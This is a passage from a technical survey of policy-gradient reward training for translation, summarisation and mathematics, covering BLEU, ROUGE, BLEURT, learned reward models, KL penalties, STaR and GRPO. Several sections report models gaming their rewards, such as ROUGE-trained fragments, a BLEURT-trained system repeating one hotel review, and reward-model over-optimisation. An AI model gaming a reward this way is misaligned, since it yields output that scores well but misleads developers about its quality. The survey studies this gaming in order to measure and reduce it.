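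More recent results also suggest that the gains depend on how much a model has left to learn. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained a multilingual translation model on automatic quality scores in 13 languages. Gains on chrF++, a metric that counts shared character sequences, tended to be largest where the model started out weakest, at about 5 points for Traditional Chinese but only 0.1 for Arabic. The Chinese gain may partly reflect one easily corrected fault, since the model was known to confuse Traditional with Simplified Chinese. Swahili was an exception, gaining about 2 points despite having the highest starting score.

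Nobody has fully explained why a constant reward raised BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not reproduce the gain, even with the model already trained on the talks. But the constant reward raised the top probability by only 1% in that test, compared with 25% for the BLEU reward, so they hardly tested whether a more peaked model would score higher. The two studies also differed in their data, learning rates and whether they scored words or whole sentences. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) proves that a related method can improve a model even when every sample has an advantage of 1. However, the proof assumes that the model has already shifted from its starting point to favour better tokens, and does not explain why it would.

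BLEU scores on text like the training data may also miss some of the benefits. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, applied minimum risk training to a German–English model that had seen only medical texts. BLEU on medical texts barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8. On legal, computing and religious texts and film subtitles, it rose from 11.2 to 12.0. Human evaluators found that the share of hallucinations, fluent translations unrelated to the source, fell from 33% to 26%. Wang and Sennrich attribute the improvement to training on the model's own output, which reduces exposure bias. They did not test an uninformative reward, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the BLEU reward.

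### Making the reward count

Choshen and two of his co-authors later tried to make reward training more effective. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) blamed the size of the vocabulary, since training can only score the words a model samples. They cut the target vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000. Averaged over four language pairs, the gain from minimum risk training rose from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points, and reference words moved up from much lower ranks. However, the small-vocabulary models were worse overall, and weaker models often have more to gain.

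They then kept a full vocabulary but took its word representations from BERT, a language model that gives related words similar representations, so that learning about one word also affects related words. The final system beat ordinary reward training by 1.5 BLEU points and in human ratings. About 1.1 of those points were present after likelihood training with the BERT representations, before reward training began. The gain from reward training itself rose from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

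In *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (2022), Donato, Yu and colleagues changed how rewards are compared during training. With a baseline averaged over many sentences, like the one Kiegeland and Kreutzer used, a poor translation of an easy sentence may score above the baseline and the best translation of a hard sentence may score below it. The model then becomes more certain about easy sentences and less certain about hard ones. Donato and colleagues think this explains why REINFORCE and PPO often collapsed during training.

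Their algorithm, MAD, samples 12 translations of each sentence, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. Every sentence then has both positive and negative examples. MAD also gives less weight to translations that are unusually probable or improbable, to keep the model from always reinforcing its favourite. Averaged over nine translation tasks, the BLEU scores were:

| Training | Greedy output | Beam search |
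|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| PPO | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Minimum risk training | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| MAD | 27.8 | 28.2 |

Donato and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and found that comparing translations of the same sentence mattered most. All these methods continued training on the data already used for likelihood training, so a model could still learn something from familiar text. The gains in earlier studies must therefore have been small partly because the algorithms were weaker. MAD did not fully solve the problem of peakiness, since its samples still became less varied during training, though more slowly.

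A constant reward would give MAD no training signal, because subtracting the mean reward leaves zero. Donato and colleagues instead tested whether different rewards produced different models. On German–English TED talks, training on BLEU gave a BLEU of 32.1 and a score of 58.6 on BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Training on BLEURT raised that score to 62.3 but gave a BLEU of 29.5, below the likelihood model's 30.1. If the gains had come only from a side effect such as sharpening, the choice of reward should have made little difference.

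Random rewards are a better control for methods like this, because the differences between them remain after the subtraction. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used them in *BLEUBERI*, which trained models to follow general instructions with GRPO, a method that also compares responses to the same prompt. Random rewards had little effect on a 7-billion-parameter model, raising its average score over four benchmarks from 34.3 to 35.3, while training on BLEU raised it to 44.6. For a 3-billion-parameter model, random rewards lowered the score from 30.1 to 25.8, and BLEU raised it to 33.8. Likelihood training on the same reference answers gave scores of 40.0 and 32.2, lower than BLEU for both models, but it did slightly better than BLEU for a third. In mathematics, however, some models did improve when trained on random rewards.

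## Learned quality scores as rewards in translation and summarisation, 2017–2026

Training on a reward can change what a model writes without making readers like the output more. In Google's 2016 test, reward training raised BLEU by 0.81 points but left human ratings almost unchanged. A summarisation study published the next year found a much worse mismatch between metric scores and human ratings.

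### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They used self-critical training, with the greedy output as the baseline and ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference. For 100 articles, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated each summary on a scale from 1 to 10.

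| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE scores in the table and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in broken sentences. One about a racing driver finished with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood model's more readable one. ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the reference summary, so a stray "in" can count as much as one inside a sentence. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but this produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

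Adding likelihood training solved the readability problem. The likelihood loss had a weight of only 0.0016 and the reward loss 0.9984, partly because the two losses differ in size. Readers rated the mixed model above the likelihood model on both scales, so training on ROUGE helped as long as something else kept the text fluent. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) likewise suggests that a heavy weight on ROUGE-L in a combined reward can degrade the output.

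### A reward learned from human comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replaced ROUGE with a network that predicts which of two summaries a person would choose. At OpenAI, they collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. Their reward model reads a post x and a summary y and outputs a number r(x, y). Training minimises

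$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where y⁺ is the summary the person chose and y⁻ is the other one. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would choose that summary.

Stiennon and colleagues then used this score as the reward in PPO. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries of a likelihood-trained model ten times as large in 43% of comparisons. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference for the reward-trained models by about 5 percentage points.

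"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also compared ROUGE and the reward model as targets without using policy gradients. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the same likelihood-trained model, kept the one that scored highest on each target, and had people judge it. As the number of candidates grew, summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner and at a much lower level than those chosen by the reward model. Only the selection rule differed, so the training algorithm can't explain the result.

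ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by the likelihood-trained models, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, of pairs written by the model trained on human feedback. The reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs.

The reward models had faults of their own. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody asks for advice, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end. Such faults matter most during training, because a summarisation model that happens to add the question gets a higher reward and will add it more often.

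### The KL penalty and over-optimisation

To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty, as He and Deng had for phrase-based translation. The full reward for a summary was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here p_ref is the likelihood-trained model from which reward training starts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so training maximises

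$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and large when the new model often writes texts that the old one would almost never write. The reward model has seen few such texts, so its scores for them are the least reliable. The penalty also discourages the model from settling on a single response. For the larger of the two final models, the divergence was 14, so a typical summary it wrote was about e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, times as probable as before training.

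The earlier example with three responses shows how the penalty works. The model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only B is good. Suppose that a learned metric scores A at 0 and B at 1, but C at 1.5 because it misses a fault in C. The probabilities that maximise J are the original ones multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled to add up to 1:

| β | KL | Average metric score | Probability of B |
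|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 1.49 | 0.02 |

As the penalty weakens, the metric score keeps rising, but the chance of a good response peaks at 0.46 and then falls almost to zero. At first, B and C both gain probability from A. Once A has little probability left, C gains it mainly from B. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score, such as this metric, past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving.

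Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. They trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

Measuring this with people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models on a proxy's score and tracked the gold score. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.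 With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n, then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

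Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy faster.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model reached at a given KL, but not the gold score, so its effect on real quality was like that of stopping training early. In the table above, too, changing β only selects a different row. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty can limit how far a model moves from its starting point, but developers still need another measure of quality to choose that limit.

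The rise and fall is better established than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, measuring quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of comparison data.

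### Training translation systems on BLEURT

In 2019 Wieting and colleagues rewarded translations for being close in meaning to the reference, measured by comparing vector representations of the two sentences. Translation researchers also already had metrics trained on human ratings. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained on one of these, BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference. For each source sentence they generated ten candidates with beam search and trained the model to rank the candidate with the highest BLEURT score above the one with the lowest. This method also uses a metric to choose among the model's own translations, but it isn't a policy gradient.

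| Trained on | German–English BLEU | German–English BLEURT | Japanese–English BLEU | Japanese–English BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.21 | 0.167 | 28.81 | 0.154 |
| Smoothed BLEU | 30.98 | 0.164 | 28.92 | 0.174 |
| BLEURT | 28.94 | 0.195 | 20.75 | 0.202 |

Shu and colleagues then asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare translations of 50 sentences for each of three language pairs. The workers judged that the BLEURT-trained models kept the meaning better than the likelihood-trained models on 24% of sentences and worse on 22%. The BLEU-trained models kept it better than the likelihood-trained models on 26% and worse on 16%. Compared directly with the BLEU-trained models, the BLEURT-trained models did better on 27% and worse on 23%. The workers also judged how much of the content the translations covered. The BLEURT-trained models covered more than the likelihood-trained models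 on 23% of sentences and less on 17%, while the BLEU-trained models covered more than the likelihood-trained models on 22% and less on 16%.

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT tends to improve meaning and coverage. But each comparison used only about 150 sentences, so most of the differences could be due to chance, and they don't show that BLEURT is a better reward than BLEU. The Japanese result is more informative about BLEU as a measure, because training on BLEURT cut the BLEU score by eight points, yet readers were almost evenly split on whether the new translations were better.

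All of these systems translated into English, which may have hidden a serious flaw. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied minimum risk training with BLEURT in six translation directions. From English to German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the model produced the same sentence, which praised a hotel's location and helpful staff, 689 times. It produced that sentence another 386 times with only the capitalisation of one letter changed.

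BLEURT does not use the source sentence, and it gave this hotel review a high score against almost any reference, such as 0.87 against "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The training data for English–German translation contains many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT has the same bias because its training data came partly from the same corpora. Training on BLEURT also ruined English–Chinese translation, but caused no collapse in the three directions into English.

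BARTScore rates a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it, and training on it led a German–English system to repeat "Mallorca!" Training on COMET, a learned metric that reads the source as well as the reference, caused no such collapse but lowered English–German BLEU by 15%. Yan and colleagues point out that their method finds a fault in one metric only when another metric does not share it.

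They tested two remedies on the English–German system. Giving likelihood training 40% to 60% of the weight kept the other metrics from falling. The second remedy combined BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning. With either combination, the model again wrote a different translation for practically every test sentence, because a hotel review with an undeservedly high BLEURT score gains little if its score on the second metric is low.

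### Rewards without references

BLEURT requires reference translations, which are scarce for many languages. Quality estimation needs only the source and the translation, so developers can train on text in a single language. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, using several quality-estimation models trained on human ratings. They sampled eight translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the translation model to raise its likelihood.

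Some scores were badly wrong. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, one of the scoring models gave a correct English translation 2.84. It gave 4.58 to a German translation and 5.60 to a translation that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone. Such mistranslations were rare at first, but whenever one got the highest score of the eight candidates, the translation model learned from it, and they could spread quickly late in training.

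The quality-estimation score rose throughout training. In three of the four main settings, though, BLEURT fell at some point. The worst case was a translation model trained on two language pairs with little data, English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, in both directions:

| Training | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Quality estimation | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| Quality estimation with two checks | 79.3 | 65.9 |

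The two checks rejected any translation that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. These checks turned a loss of 18 BLEURT points into a gain of 6.5, but they don't catch a fluent, inaccurate translation of reasonable length.

He and colleagues also asked professional translators to compare translations from a model trained with the checks to those from the likelihood-trained model it started from. The translators judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Those figures include ties, so they are better evidence that the training seldom did harm than that it often helped.

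### Metric interference

COMET rose by 2.4 points in the run that ruined the translations. The quality-estimation reward was closely related to COMET, and He and colleagues suspect that both failed to detect text in the wrong language. They add that most good translation metrics are trained on the same collection of human ratings, so training a system on one can inflate its scores on others. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this problem metric interference. It also arises without training, when a system uses a metric to choose among several translations it has generated. Scores from the same metric or a related one then become distorted and agree less well with human judgement.

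The problem affects comparisons between language models too. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 models to reason about a sentence before translating it. They used GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares responses to the same prompt, and 13,130 training examples. A response in the wrong format received a reward of −3. Any other response received 1 plus its BLEU, its score from the quality-estimation model COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two. They left out the KL penalty because it seemed to keep the models from exploring responses of different lengths. These are the English–Chinese scores for the 3-billion-parameter model, together with those of a much larger model that had no such training:

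| Model | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| Trained on BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| Trained on COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| Trained on both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 39.29 | 69.04 | 76.97 |

Training on COMETKiwi gave the best COMETKiwi score, while training on BLEU lowered XCOMET, a learned metric that uses a reference. But the combined reward gave the best BLEU among the trained models, as it also did from Chinese to English. COMETKiwi may have helped separate good translations from bad ones when neither shared many words with the reference.

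Feng and colleagues point out that the small COMETKiwi-trained model has a higher COMETKiwi score than the 72-billion-parameter model. This is a clear case of metric interference, because only the small model was trained on the metric. The two are level on XCOMET, which is related to COMETKiwi, and the small model is 15 points behind on BLEU. BLEU may score good translations too low when their wording differs from the reference, so the real difference in quality could be smaller than 15 points suggests, and human ratings would be needed to settle it.

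### Closing the gaps in a reward

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that newer quality-estimation models still had many of the same blind spots. Their reward was MetricX, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best) and was among the best metrics at matching human ratings. In one example, a model asked to translate an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese gave the translation twice and scored −2.91. A Korean translation scored higher, at −2.36, as did a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry, at −2.05. An English paraphrase scored −3.08, only slightly below the model's output. In some language directions, models trained on such scores learned to repeat the source sentence.

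Their method, WALAR, adds two checks to the MetricX score:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

F measures how well the words of the two sentences match. A multilingual network represents each word as a vector, and a program pairs source and target words that have similar meanings in context. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, recall is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source, and F is their harmonic mean. If nine words of a ten-word source have a match in a ten-word translation, F is 0.9, which adds 18 points. If the translation has five extra words, precision falls to 0.6 and F to 0.72, which adds 14.4 points. That loss of 3.6 points is several times the 0.9 points by which the translation with the invented clause scored higher on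 MetricX.

In the word check, a copied word matches itself perfectly, so a model could gain reward by leaving source words untranslated. The ordinary language detector often missed such mixed output, so Liu and colleagues added a second detector that finds passages in another language and removes them before the program computes F.

Liu and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on text in 22 source languages, using GRPO with a small KL penalty, and tested them on 1,414 language directions. The new model outperformed LLaMAX, one of the strongest open multilingual models, by a large margin, and a human evaluation also supported the method. They used MetricX in evaluation as well as training, this time with references, which risks metric interference. They reduced that risk by giving translations in the wrong language the lowest possible score, and by also reporting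 a version of BLEU and the judgements of Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash.

### BLEU as a reward for general instructions

Chang and colleagues trained models to answer all kinds of requests and found that BLEU, despite the poor record of overlap metrics, did nearly as well as a learned reward even on creative tasks. On those tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7 after training on BLEU, 67.2 after training with the same algorithm on a reward model, and 60.4 after likelihood training. Their models also gained far more from BLEU than from random rewards. BERTScore and a combination of BLEU and ROUGE did about as well as BLEU, and BLEU training also worked when language models had written all the reference answers.

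One possible reason is that BLEU's errors differ from those of a learned metric. BLEU can give a good answer a low score because the wording differs from the reference, but it can't give a high score to a text that shares no words with the reference. The hotel review that BLEURT scored too highly would have a BLEU of zero against "123". A model can still exploit word overlap, as Paulus and colleagues' model did when it raised its ROUGE scores with sentence fragments that shared words with the reference. BLEU's low scores for good answers also matter less when training compares several responses to the same request, because training then depends on which response is closer to the reference, even if all the scores are low. Chang and colleagues also started from models with no earlier instruction training, so even a rough score may have been enough for the models to learn what a good answer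 looks like.

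## Rewarding correct answers in mathematics, 2021–2026

In translation and summarisation, every reward only approximated what readers wanted, and models learned to score well without always writing better texts. Many mathematics problems allow a more direct reward, because a program can check the final answer against the correct one.

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the task is to find Jeff's share. One solution divides 100 by 5 to find Brad's share, 20, and multiplies it by 4. Another calls Brad's share x and solves x + 4x = 100. Both reach 80 and earn the full reward of 1, but BLEU would score either one low against the other because they share few word sequences. A third solution sets up the same equation, wrongly concludes that x is 25, and answers 100. It gets a reward of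 0, even though most of its text matches a correct solution.

Mathematics also suits policy gradients because pretrained models already succeed some of the time. The chance of a reward is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that reach the right answer, so the model doesn't have to produce one particular text. Before any reward training, DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American competition for school students. If every problem had that success rate, 16 samples would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. In practice, the model may almost never solve the hardest problems, but it succeeds often enough overall to learn.

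### Choosing among sampled solutions

Researchers first used answer checks to choose among a model's solutions, without changing the model that wrote them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps each. After likelihood training on the written solutions, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved only about a fifth of the test problems, and 5.2% if it had to give the answer without writing any steps. Extrapolating from models of several sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80%, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

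Their alternative was a verifier, a second language model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct:

1. Train a model, the generator, on the written solutions for two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. Train the verifier to predict these labels.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions and output the one that the verifier scores highest.

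With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a likelihood-trained model with 175 billion parameters. The labels required no human work beyond the answer key, but some solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning were labeled correct.

In these experiments, accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to about 400 and then fell, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Gao and colleagues later measured this over-optimisation with reward models. Likelihood training also reduced the variety of the solutions. As it continued, single-guess accuracy kept improving, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply after the first few passes. Both selection and reward training depend on that variety, so Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the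 generator early.

Their verifier made a prediction after every token, so it was a value function of the kind Sutton and colleagues had recommended in 2000. It learned more slowly than a verifier that judged only complete solutions, but it ended up more accurate and overfitted less.

### STaR as a policy gradient

Selection has to generate 100 solutions every time someone asks a question. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, uses the correct solutions to improve the generator itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described the following loop:

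1. Give the model a few worked examples and have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every training problem.
2. Keep the responses whose final answer is right.
3. Train the original model on these responses by likelihood.
4. Use the new model to write the next set of responses, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

This looks like ordinary likelihood training, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates a policy gradient. Let r be the model's reasoning, a its answer and a* the correct answer, and let the reward be 1 if a = a* and 0 otherwise. The expected reward over all the problems x is

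$$J(\theta)=\sum_x\mathbb{E}_{(r,a)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf 1(a=a^*)\big]$$

By the identity behind REINFORCE, its gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_x\mathbb{E}_{(r,a)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf 1(a=a^*)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(r,a\mid x)\big]$$

The factor 𝟏(a = a*) removes wrong responses and gives correct ones a weight of 1, leaving the likelihood gradient on the model's own correct responses. In the earlier example with three responses, a thousand samples would contain about 300 copies of the correct response B. Each copy contributes 0.7 to the gradient for B's logit, so 300 copies give an average of 300 × 0.7 / 1,000 = 0.21 over all the samples, which matches the exact gradient.

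The match holds for the first small training step, when the model being trained is still the one that wrote the samples. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR departs from it by using the model's most likely response instead of a random sample, and by taking many steps on the same data. STaR also departs from it by restarting from the original model in every round, because the responses then come from a different model than the one being trained.

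The objective also depends on how many correct responses the trainer keeps. Keeping all of them weights each problem in proportion to its success rate p, as in the formula for ∇J. Keeping one random correct response per problem gives an average update of ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. For problems the model solves at least once, this is the objective that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* recommends, which gives hard problems more weight.

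Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the model solved 3.1% of problems when given only worked examples, 5.8% after likelihood training to give the answers directly, and 10.1% after STaR. STaR scored higher although it trained the model on its own solutions to a quarter of the problems, while direct training used all of the answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for direct training.

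STaR has no baseline, so the model learns nothing from wrong responses, and training stalls once it stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer to each problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the result as if no hint had been given. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5% but the GSM8K score only to 10.7%. They describe the method as off-policy sampling, although they did not apply importance weights.

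The loop also needs some initial success, and GPT-2 could not start it even on simple addition. In a simplified setting, *RL-STaR* (2024) derives how good the starting model must be and proves that a model meeting this condition will converge to the best possible reasoner. Questions with few possible answers cause the opposite problem, because guessing succeeds so often that much of the reasoning in the training set is bad.

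### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on every step, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Their reward training was a version of STaR with 96 samples per problem. They also trained two kinds of verifier. One learned from final answers, as in Cobbe and colleagues' work. The other learned from 9,856 labelled steps, which people produced by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions written by the model.

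At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions. The system then chose the most common answer or let a verifier weight the votes.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, five worked examples in the prompt | Most common | 41.5% |
| The model's own solutions with right answers | Most common | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% |
| Human solutions | Verifier trained on answers | 14.8% |
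| Human solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% |
| Human solutions, then reward from the answer verifier | Verifier trained on answers | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then reward from the step verifier | Verifier trained on steps | 12.9% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence for training on correctness. Training on about 7,000 human-written solutions lowered the error rate only 1.2 points more than training on the answer key did. In the last four rows, labels for individual steps made no clear difference to the error rate, but they mattered more for whether the reasoning behind a right answer was sound. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. A 70-billion-parameter model passed that mark with the lowest error rate, 12.7%, though it needed 96 samples per problem to do so.

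Uesato and colleagues also found that the predictions of the verifier trained on answers matched the human labels for steps more closely than they matched the answer labels used to train it. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. If it holds more generally, a model can learn a good deal about which steps are right from final answers alone, probably because bad steps lead to wrong answers more often than good ones do.

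### GRPO

STaR discards wrong responses, and PPO, the usual policy-gradient method for language models at the time, needs a second network, typically as large as the language model, to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which learns from wrong responses without the second network. GRPO samples several responses to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. MAD had computed advantages this way for translation in 2022.

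For each batch of problems, GRPO does the following:

1. Sample a group of G responses to each problem from the current model, which becomes the "old" model as soon as training changes the parameters.
2. Give each response a reward Rᵢ.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage Aᵢ.
4. Take one or more gradient steps that raise the objective below, then return to step 1.

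$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s},\qquad \bar R=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad s^2=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2$$

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and ρ is the current model's probability for a token divided by the old model's probability for it. The last term is the KL penalty. This token-by-token version appears in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

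At the first gradient step every ρ is 1, and the gradient of each term is Aᵢ ∇log p, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. Later steps reuse responses sampled before the model was updated. The ratio ρ corrects for this, and clipping keeps the model from moving too far based on those older responses. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct response had a probability of 0.50 when it was sampled. The term for that token grows until the probability reaches 0.60, then stays constant and contributes no gradient. For a token in a wrong response with the same initial probability, the gradient disappears once the probability falls below 0.40. If the probability has moved the wrong way, for instance from 0.50 to 0.30 in a correct response, the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient pushes the probability back.

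For a group of eight with two correct responses, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups work out as follows:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | If correct, without dividing | If wrong, without dividing |
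|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A correct response gets a large positive advantage when most of the eight responses are wrong, and a wrong response gets a large negative advantage when most are right. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient of the reward.

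Later in 2024, *Tulu 3*, which describes a family of open language models, gave this kind of training its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The models were trained with RLVR last, after likelihood training on example responses and training on comparisons between responses. The name covers any policy-gradient training whose reward comes from checking correctness, so RLVR does not have to use GRPO.

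### The reward in DeepSeek-R1

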